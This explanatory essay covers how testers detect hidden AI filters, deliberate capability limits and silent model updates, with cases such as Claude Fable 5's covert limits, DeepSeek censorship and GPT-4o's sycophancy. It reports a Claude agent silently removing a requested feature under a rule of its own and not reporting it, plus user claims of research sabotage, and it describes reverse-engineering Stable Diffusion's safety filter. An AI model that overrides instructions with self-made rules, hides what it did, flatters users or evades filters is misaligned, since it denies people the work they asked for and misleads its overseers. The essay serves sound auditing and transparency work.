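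The calculation assumes that each pair is independent evidence. Forty notices built from one template, with only the name of the school changed, are closer to one pair repeated forty times. It also assumes that the tester planned from the start to test only one term. Someone who tries 20 terms that make no difference has up to an 8% chance of getting at least one result this strong, and readers who see only that result can't correct for the other 19.

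Even a valid p-value of 0.004 doesn't show why the app blocked the request, because replacing "election" with "picnic" changes both the word and the subject. Further harmless requests can separate the two. A request for a reminder to parents of the day they choose the school council keeps the subject without using the word. A request for a reading list on the theological doctrine of election uses the word for a different subject. If the app blocks the reading list and allows the reminder, it is probably matching words. The opposite result suggests that the app responds to meaning, but a classifier, the model's training or the system prompt could each produce that result.

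### Four causes of the same block

| Possible cause | Typical signs | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Word list: a program searches for exact terms | Blocks the term in every sense; stock notice; the answer may stop at the word itself | A classifier that leans heavily on one word |
| Classifier: a separate model scores the text | Blocks paraphrases too; stock notice; the answer may break off partway | A refusal that the app replaces with a stock notice |
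| Trained refusal: the model learned to decline | Wording varies; the refusal persists through the developer interface | A rule in a system prompt that the tester doesn't know about |
| System prompt: the operator's text tells the model to decline | Wording varies; the refusal disappears when the same model runs without that text | A filter that only the app uses |

None of these signs is reliable alone, and Anthropic's documentation for developers shows why, because it describes what its filters do behind the screen.

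Response time doesn't reliably show whether a filter blocked a request or the model refused it. A filter that checks the request first can stop it almost at once, while a model needs time to write a refusal, but a short refusal is also quick. A block can also delay the response. Anthropic notes that if one model's classifier stops a request and a second model takes over, the wait for the first words includes the failed attempt.

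An answer that stops mid-sentence is better evidence of a filter than a complete refusal, since a model that declines usually finishes its sentence. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can stop an answer while it is still arriving. A dropped connection or a length limit can also cut an answer short, so users should check whether the break recurs at the same kind of content. When a developer uses automatic fallback and asks for the whole answer at once, Anthropic discards the partial text, so the answer appears to have been blocked before any output.

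Stock wording is a similarly imperfect sign of a filter. Anthropic returns a short explanation with each classifier block but warns developers that the wording may change, so varied wording doesn't rule out a filter.

Differences between the app and the developer interface need the most care, because testers often take them as proof of a hidden system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the same classifiers lead to different results in the two places. In the app, a flagged request goes to an older Claude Opus model and the user sees a notice. Through the main developer interface, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason. A tester could therefore get an answer in the app and a block through the developer interface even though the same rule applies in both.

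The strongest evidence of what a filter blocks is a label from the operator. Anthropic attaches a category to many blocks, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm", which covers help with building competing AI models. Classifier blocks and the model's own refusals share one stop code, according to Anthropic's billing guide, but the category shows which classifier acted. Some refusals have no category, so their cause is unclear. Anthropic also acknowledges that harmless work can trigger the filters. It charges for some blocked requests even when they produce no output, to deter large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, so a large good-faith test can become expensive.

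### Stable Diffusion's safety filter

Outsiders have occasionally been able to inspect a filter directly instead of inferring what it blocks. When Stability AI and its partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the download included a safety filter but hardly any explanation of what it blocked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the filter in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

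The filter checks the finished picture, not the user's prompt. It uses a model called CLIP, which places images and text in the same numerical space, to convert the picture into an embedding, or list of numbers. It then compares this embedding with 17 stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. If the similarity to any of them passes a set threshold, the user gets a black image. The developers had published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran many candidate words and phrases through CLIP and looked for ones whose embeddings matched the stored ones.

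All 17 concepts were sexual. The filter had no concept for violence or gore, so it would pass violent or gory pictures unless they also resembled something on the list. A few other concepts, relating to young children, made the filter stricter about the sexual ones.

Matched pairs could have shown that the filter blocked nudity and allowed gore, but they could hardly show that its list left out violence altogether. Even if 50 violent pictures pass, the filter might still check for violence with a high threshold. Anyone who downloaded the filter could repeat the analysis and get the same answer, which is rare in this field because operators of commercial chatbots seldom publish their filters.

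### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped, sometimes mid-sentence, and displayed an error saying it was unable to produce a response. Users then tried other names and found a handful that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Edwards (2024) described the pattern for Ars Technica in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*.

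Nearly every sign pointed to a filter outside the model. The error message always had the same wording, the answer broke off where the name should have appeared, and OpenAI's developer interface could produce the same names. Similar names caused no problem, which made a list of exact names more likely than a classifier. Users could make a matched pair of prompts by changing only the surname, and because the block happened nearly every time, a few tries by different people were enough to confirm it.

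Users did much worse at explaining why the names were blocked. A popular theory held that David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, had arranged to have his name removed, but he denied it. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the name soon worked again. The motive for blocking some of the other names was easier to guess. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and Turley, a law professor, had complained that it falsely accused him of sexual harassment. OpenAI did not publish the list or its reasons for each name, so these explanations are good inferences but unconfirmed.

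### Political refusals in Chinese models

Chinese chatbots are well suited to this kind of testing because China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and testers have a fair idea of which subjects to try.

For the WIRED article *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025), Yang questioned the model DeepSeek-R1 in DeepSeek's own app, on an American hosting service and on a private computer. Asked in the app how the authorities treat Chinese journalists, the model began a detailed answer, which was then replaced by a stock suggestion to talk about maths and coding. Outside the app, answers no longer vanished, but on some subjects the model still declined to answer or gave the Chinese government's position. This showed two layers of censorship, a filter in the app and the model's own training. Yang could tell them apart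 because DeepSeek lets anyone download the model.

It is hard to measure how often a model refuses. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, tested DeepSeek-R1 with 1,360 prompts on sensitive subjects and reported in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* (2025) that it refused about 85%. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked Chinese and American models the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%.

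A refusal rate depends on the questions as well as the model. Promptfoo wrote its prompts to provoke refusals, which probably explains much of the gap between 85% and 36%. Pan and Xu's comparison is more useful because they gave every model the same questions. The American models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were already old when the paper appeared, so the percentages shouldn't be taken to describe the chatbots people use at the end of 2026.

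The comparison shows that Chinese models refuse more, but not which layer is responsible. A stricter test would also pair questions within one model, for instance by asking about the 1989 protests in Beijing and in Leipzig. If the model answers one and declines the other, a general reluctance to discuss protest can't explain the difference.

Pan and Xu also found that when the Chinese models did respond, their answers were shorter and less accurate, which a count of refusals would not show. An operator who wanted to restrict a subject without anyone noticing could let the model answer but make the answers worse, and Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that it was doing this.

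### Claude Fable 5's invisible limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Requests on cybersecurity or biology could set off classifiers that passed them to the older Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice when this happened. The model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, also described a safeguard against helping with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The card's examples of such work were pipelines for a model's initial training, systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design.

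Under this safeguard, the user would get a worse answer, with no notice and no switch to another model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original passage. Anthropic wrote that it would "limit effectiveness" by methods such as changing the prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

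Users learned of these limits from Anthropic's own document rather than by testing. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the outcry within hours of the release to one paragraph of that document. The developer Jonathon Ready opened a critical post the same day by saying he hadn't expected to read this in a model card.

Some press accounts described the limits incorrectly. The original card disclosed them and stated that they did not involve switching models, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had noticed the model quietly sending requests to a less capable one, and that the documentation didn't disclose this. Anthropic had a separate, visible safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but The News International's *Anthropic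 explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) described the limits as protection against it.

The phrase "secret sabotage" spread quickly. Goldman quotes it from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. The News International attributes the phrase to the research firm SemiAnalysis, among others. Secrecy set this safeguard apart, because people expect to be told when a tool won't do what they ask. Ready had trained his own ranking model for a small travel app. He explained in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that if Claude gave him bad advice on it, he couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect.

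"Sabotage" also expressed a suspicion about Anthropic's motive. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Lambert thought Anthropic had the right to restrict the model, but found it telling that the hidden safeguard covered the one area where users might become competitors. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology.

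Anthropic changed course almost immediately, telling Goldman and WIRED on 10 June that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time and give developers a reason for the block. The card's 11 June revision describes the new arrangement and records the change in its changelog. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but wished the company had dropped the whole category.

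### Should a safeguard ever be hidden?

Anthropic defended the hidden safeguard largely by arguing that people can probe a visible one. Its statement, reproduced by Willison, said that a visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could cover a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. When it made them visible, it warned that harmless requests would trigger the filter more often for a while.

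The company imposed the restriction because it worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, accepted that aim as legitimate, even if part of the motive was competitive, but called hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

Anthropic was right about how notices affect probing. With a notice, a prober can see whether each request triggered the filter, which is what a matched pair needs. Without one, the prober has to measure the quality of the responses. Suppose Fable 5 normally completed 80% of a set of tasks and the hidden limits cut that to 60%. A tester would need about 80 restricted tasks and 80 unrestricted ones for a good chance of detecting the drop. The two sets would also have to be equally difficult, which is hard to arrange when the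 restricted tasks are frontier research.

But an honest customer who wants to know why the work is going badly faces the same obstacle. A well-funded rival can afford to run those tests, or to compare several companies' models on every task, but Ready can't. The 0.03% figure is an average over everyone who uses Claude, so somebody whose job falls inside the category could still meet the limits every day. The stronger point in Anthropic's favour is that it disclosed the policy at all. If it had left the paragraph out, users would probably have needed much longer than two days to find the limits, and might never have found them.

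### The sabotage claims of November 2026

Five months later, users did try to infer a hidden limit from behaviour. On 24 November, Pietro Schirano, a startup founder and former Anthropic contractor, claimed that Claude models tried to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Others agreed, and screenshots of the outdated system card circulated again, as Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*.

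The evidence was weak. One developer compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini had trained for 4,000, and used Gemini to look for deliberate slowdowns in his other projects. He compared only one pair of models and relied on a competitor's product to check Claude's work. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German analysis published on 28 November, found no independent investigation that others could retrace.

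Several users also treated Claude's own admissions as proof. Drew Breunig, another startup founder, replied that questioning a model about its conduct proves nothing, because models nearly always apologise, even when they made the right choice. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, includes his reply. A model's admission, like a system prompt it recites, is not reliable evidence.

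Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He confirmed that Anthropic had held back some of the AI research skills of its newest model, Fable 5.2, during training, so that it performed roughly like Opus 5.5 on tasks such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic had announced this limit at the launch. Arbus thought many of the complaints came from "overcaution", in which Claude follows too rigidly the rules it has made for itself during a long task.

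An agent may also block something under a rule of its own, a cause that the usual four leave out. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, published logs in which a Claude agent seemed to accept an instruction to let users filter matches by race, then removed the feature under its own rule and didn't report it. If Pearl's reading of the logs is right, that rule need not have been in any word list, classifier or system prompt. A tester could look for it in the record of the session, but would not expect it to recur reliably in a new session.

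Users can test Anthropic's account by giving both models matched tasks, because the account implies different results for different kinds of work. According to KIberblick, the company says the training limit spares ordinary machine learning research. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 should therefore score about the same on optimising chip code, while Fable 5.2 should keep whatever advantage it has elsewhere. It would count against Anthropic's account if Fable 5.2 did clearly worse than Opus 5.5 on enough ordinary machine learning tasks, scored by someone who didn't know which model had produced which answer.

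## Telling a silent change from chance

A matched pair compares two requests on the same day, but to show that a chatbot has changed, a tester has to compare answers to the same requests on two dates. By the time anyone suspects a change, it is too late to collect the earlier answers, so most people compare today's answers with their memory of last month's. Memory is poor evidence, yet in several cases users were right when the company's own tests showed nothing wrong.

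### Why an unchanged system can seem worse

Bad luck alone produces many complaints. If a chatbot fails 12% of the time at a type of task, a person who tries ten such tasks has about an 11% chance of seeing three or more failures. Among a million people who do this, roughly 109,000 will see that many, and those who post about it will find plenty of others who agree.

A model can also seem to get worse because its users or their tasks have changed. In July 2023, when many people believed that GPT-4 was deteriorating, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and they were noticing more of its flaws. People who trust a product tend to give it harder work. A programmer's project also grows, so a request that involved two files in March may involve forty in June.

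Some differences are real but don't affect everyone. In an A/B test, a company gives a small group of users a different version and compares them with other users, so one user may see a change that another doesn't. Memory features can also change the answers one person gets while the model stays the same.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) shows how hard it is to rule out every other explanation for a change in a model's behaviour. It analyses four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1, during which the model asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. The decline remained when the researchers held the mix of users' emotional states at its first-week level, so a change in how users felt doesn't explain it. But the same people kept coming back, and what they had already told the chatbot could have affected its answers without OpenAI changing anything.

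Company denials are also easy to misread. When users complained about Claude 3 in April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file was the same as at launch, that every server ran the same software and that the temperature, which controls randomness, had not changed (reproduced in Willison, 2024). His statement may well have been right, but it covered only part of the deployed system. The Claude problems that Anthropic later confirmed were in the servers, the app and the system prompt.

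### Collecting a baseline

A tester needs to save a baseline while nothing seems wrong. The tester writes a fixed set of harmless prompts, runs each one several times in new conversations and keeps the full answers. Someone who doesn't know which date each answer came from can then score the baseline and later answers by the same rules.

The settings matter as much as the prompts, so a useful record includes the date and time, the app version, the model label, the type of account, the country, and whether memory and custom instructions were on. For tests run through a developer interface, it also includes the temperature and the exact model name, because some names are aliases that a company can point at a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under one such alias twice,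 two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The reasoning setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers, can hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned an open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A tester who records a baseline in one setting and a follow-up in the other could therefore mistake the change of setting for an update, or miss a real update.

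Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. Kaplan recommends what he calls a null test, which compares two samples from the same system and should find no difference. If it finds one, the method is picking up noise.

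Testing from several accounts helps to distinguish a change for all users from an A/B test. The tester also has to decide in advance which behaviour to compare, how many runs to make and what result would count as a change.

### Twelve refusals, then twenty-four

Suppose a chatbot refused 12 of 100 harmless requests in March and 24 of 100 in June. The refusal rate has doubled, which sounds conclusive. The usual test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would produce if the true rate had stayed at the average of the two, 18%:

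z = (0.24 − 0.12) ÷ √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.2

A z of 2.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which is fair evidence of a change if the tester set out to measure only refusals. The evidence is weak if the tester compared 20 behaviours, including length, politeness and spelling, and reported the one that moved. With 20 independent behaviours and no real change, the chance that at least one passes the usual 0.05 threshold is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.0025, and a p-value of 0.03 is far too high to pass.

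Collecting another 100 answers in June and testing only refusals will repeat the error if the March figure was low by luck, and nobody can collect more answers from March. A tester can guard against this by saving a baseline twice as large as the first comparison needs and leaving half of it unscored. If the first comparison shows a change, the tester can check it independently by comparing the unscored half with a new June sample.

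Smaller changes need far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 18% at the 0.05 threshold, the number of runs on each date is:

n ≈ (1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.82))² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 550

With the threshold corrected for 20 behaviours, n increases to about 1,060. With 100 runs per date, the chance of detecting the rise is about 22%, so finding no change in a sample of that size is weak evidence that the behaviour stayed the same.

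These figures are for independent runs. If the claim is about a whole subject, ten tries of each of ten prompts are closer to ten independent runs than to 100, as with pairs built from one template. Kaplan therefore counts each question as one independent unit, rather than separately counting the six paraphrases he writes of it.

Repeated checking causes another error. A tester who adds new answers every week, recalculates the p-value, and stops the first time it falls below 0.05 will raise a false alarm far more than 5% of the time, with a rate of about 19% after ten checks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values to avoid this problem. An e-value is a running score whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the tester checks.

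### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The most famous study of a chatbot getting worse is now useful mainly as a lesson in choosing test questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models were asked to think step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Fortune reported in a headline that ChatGPT had gone from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem" (Confino, 2023, *Over just a few months*).

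All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers (those divisible by a number other than 1 and themselves) and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". When every correct answer is "prime", a switch in a model's default answer to "composite" looks like a total loss of ability. Even the March version mostly didn't carry out the checks it described. In one answer, it listed the divisors to check, then called the number prime without dividing by any of them.

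Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Companies regularly adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheap, while most capabilities come from the initial training, which is too expensive to repeat. In their view, the study showed that behaviour had changed but gave no evidence that capability had declined.

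In August Chen and colleagues revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers to the test. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% in the June version. That version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper gives 99.7%, an addition error), so it scored close to the 50% that anyone would get on a balanced test by giving the same answer every time.

The March figure implies that GPT-4 got about 70% of the composites right, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had found that it got hardly any. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. Someone who answered "composite" for numbers that are even or end in 5, and "prime" for all others, would score about 84% on the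 revised test. So GPT-4 may have used a shortcut like this in March and stopped using it by June. The June version's average answer was under four characters long, which left no room for intermediate steps. GPT-4 got worse at this task with this prompt, but neither version had shown that it could test whether a number was prime.

The paper's programming result has a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. An online judge ran the code against tests, so Narayanan and Kapoor were not quite right to object that nobody had checked whether it was correct. But the marks made correct code fail. With the marks removed, the June version scored 70% and the March version about 50%, although with only 50 problems that gap is close to what chance can produce.

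The result on refusals has held up better. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. By the calculation above, p is about 0.0008, low enough to remain significant even after correcting for 20 tests.

A contributor to *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that Chen and colleagues had asked about each number only once. That would matter for a gap of a few points, but random variation can't explain a drop from 97.6% to 2.4%. A more basic limitation is that the study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered to developers under separate names, so it showed that an update can change behaviour a great deal but didn't catch OpenAI making a secret change. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor still found no evidence of lost capability, though they agreed that behaviour had changed in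 response to certain prompts.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new, sycophantic version of GPT-4o without announcing it, and users noticed the change within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday began to restore the old version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

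The new version scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results and launched it. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, and an A/B test that counts approving clicks is a poor way to catch a model that flatters people. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, which probably made the sycophancy worse. It found that memory also made it worse in some cases.

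OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. An outsider who tested ChatGPT on 23, 26 and 28 April could have got answers from three different systems: the old model, the new one, and the new one with an edited system prompt. By 30 April the old model was back. Someone who tested once in early April and once in May would have seen no change. A test of refusals wouldn't have been much use either, since the problem was excessive agreement.

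### Three faults behind the complaints about Claude

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. Anthropic found three separate infrastructure faults and published an account of them on 17 September.

The faults overlapped and had different effects. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists requests sent to the wrong servers, outputs with odd characters or broken code, and a tendency to select lower-quality responses. An earlier status notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, dates one fault in Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August. It dates another, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later added the older Opus 3 to the models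 affected by the second fault. In the worst hour, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's internal checks missed the problems, and the company found them through user reports.

A fault that affects a minority of requests is hard to see in an average. If 12% of answers are normally bad and the fault raises that to 50% for 16% of requests, the overall rate rises only to about 18%. A tester needs about 550 runs on each date to detect that change, even though the affected users are getting four times as many bad answers as before.

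The routing was also "sticky", according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial copy of Anthropic's report. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. This explains why some people found Claude barely usable while others saw nothing wrong, and it makes tests from a single account less reliable. In the extreme case, 16% of accounts always get the faulty server and the rest never do, so a tester with one account has an 84% chance of missing the fault, however many tests they run. With ten accounts that chance falls to 17%, and with twenty to 3%.

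In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users were right that Claude had got worse, but nothing published so far supports their belief that Anthropic did this deliberately. Comparing answers from before and after the decline can't settle the dispute, because a bug and a cost-saving policy could have the same effect.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

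Complaints about Claude Code followed a similar course six months later. By 14 April 2026, Fortune was reporting on them in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
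| Bug in a feature that cleared old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Poorer code; a 3% drop on one evaluation |

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes did not affect the developer interface, and each reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied with the features people used, and the first reports were hard to tell from ordinary complaints. Anthropic's staff and evaluations couldn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments masked the bug. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints "were grounded in real problems".

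Only some of these changes were silent. Anthropic explained the first in a notice inside the product, and most users kept the new default. The second was an accident. The third was an edit to the system prompt. Outsiders can sometimes find such edits in published archives of prompts, without testing any answers.

A tester who opened a new conversation for every run, as good practice requires, would never have triggered the bug, because it began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour and then persisted for the rest of that session. A careful monitoring plan therefore also needs some long, interrupted sessions like those of real users, even though they are harder to compare.

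An outsider would have struggled to measure the effect of the prompt edit too. Anthropic reported a 3% drop but not the starting score. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, someone running a separate sample of tasks on each version would need about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, which users could not easily do. Running the same tasks through Claude Code and the developer interface would have been more practical, since a decline only in Claude Code would point to the app.

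### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025 users found evidence of a change without comparing answers. ChatGPT sends technical data to the user's device with each reply, including a field that names the model. On 27 September a user reported on X that this field sometimes named "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented, when the user had selected a different model.

The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It switched models for one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found that paying customers were especially annoyed because they had chosen a model and could not turn the router off.

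How secret this was is debatable. OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would route conversations showing "acute distress" to other models, but The Decoder observed that Turley's description was broader. A user in distress is also unlikely to have read the announcement or to think to ask which model is answering.

A pseudonymous user went further and tried to work out what triggered the router. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges and concluded that any emotional or personal language was enough. The main comparison involved two requests to shorten a reply. ChatGPT answered the plain one with the selected model and sent the other, which began "That's amazing, Nexus", to the safety model. (Nexus was Lex's name for the chatbot.)

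The model field is good evidence that the switch happened, and reading it once settles what a comparison of writing styles might need hundreds of runs to show. But it provides little evidence about the rule behind the switch. The two requests differed in both the praise and the name, and Lex reported only one result for each request. All 48 exchanges came from a user who treated the chatbot as a character, so the router may have been reacting to the earlier conversation. The exchanges do show that the router sometimes acted on messages with no sign of distress, but Lex overstates the evidence for a general rule by calling it "irrefutable".

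By October, OpenAI (2025) described a revised arrangement that sent sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. Testers therefore need to record the date when they test the router, just as they do when they test the model.

### Model equality testing

All the tests described so far require someone to decide which behaviour to measure. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted a test that would detect almost any difference between two sources of text. They were mainly concerned with companies that run other firms' open models for paying developers. Such a company can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely, and may not tell its customers.

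The tester sends the same prompts to two sources and collects several answers to each. The sources can be an original model and a company's version of it, or one service on two dates. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines the averages:

discrepancy = average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B

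If pairs from A match at 15 positions on average, pairs from B at 17, and mixed pairs at 13, the discrepancy is 15 + 17 − 2 × 13 = 6. If A and B are the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the discrepancy close to zero. To see whether 6 is unusual, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the discrepancy, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy of 6 or more.

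Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, with answers of up to 50 tokens. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, so it typically missed about a quarter of such changes. It was much weaker at detecting a mild loss of precision. The test also can't run unattended at that threshold, because running it weekly on an unchanged service would produce two or three false alarms a year.

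They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They used a stricter threshold of 1%, divided by three where they ran three sets of prompts. Eleven services differed from the versions Meta had released, while chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Perplexity's services failed every test. In one example, three continuations of the same text from Perplexity all named the same publisher and year, while the original model's varied, which suggests that Perplexity's version was less random than it was set to be. By the same measure, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was.

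A difference does not necessarily mean a decline in quality, as the discrepancy was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a programming test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that Together had no advance access to the work. The code is public and an audit costs less than a dollar, so a sceptic can repeat it.

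*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. On two sets of questions, one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official API. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts it uses.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

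Regular monitoring has to be cheap. DailyBench, a project that ran standard tests on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced the cost by reading log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and its scores, and compare the average scores on two dates. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with this method costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

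To compare accuracy, they made small alterations to five open models and measured how often each test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one. The rate was 0.915 for their method and 0.670 for model equality testing, where 0.5 is chance. The main drawback is that their method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter provided.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Nearly all involved open models, which customers might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

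Monitoring of 19 OpenAI services detected no changes over a combined 6.9 years of observation. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes per year, half the overall average. The services were developer interfaces, so the result doesn't contradict the changes OpenAI has confirmed in ChatGPT.

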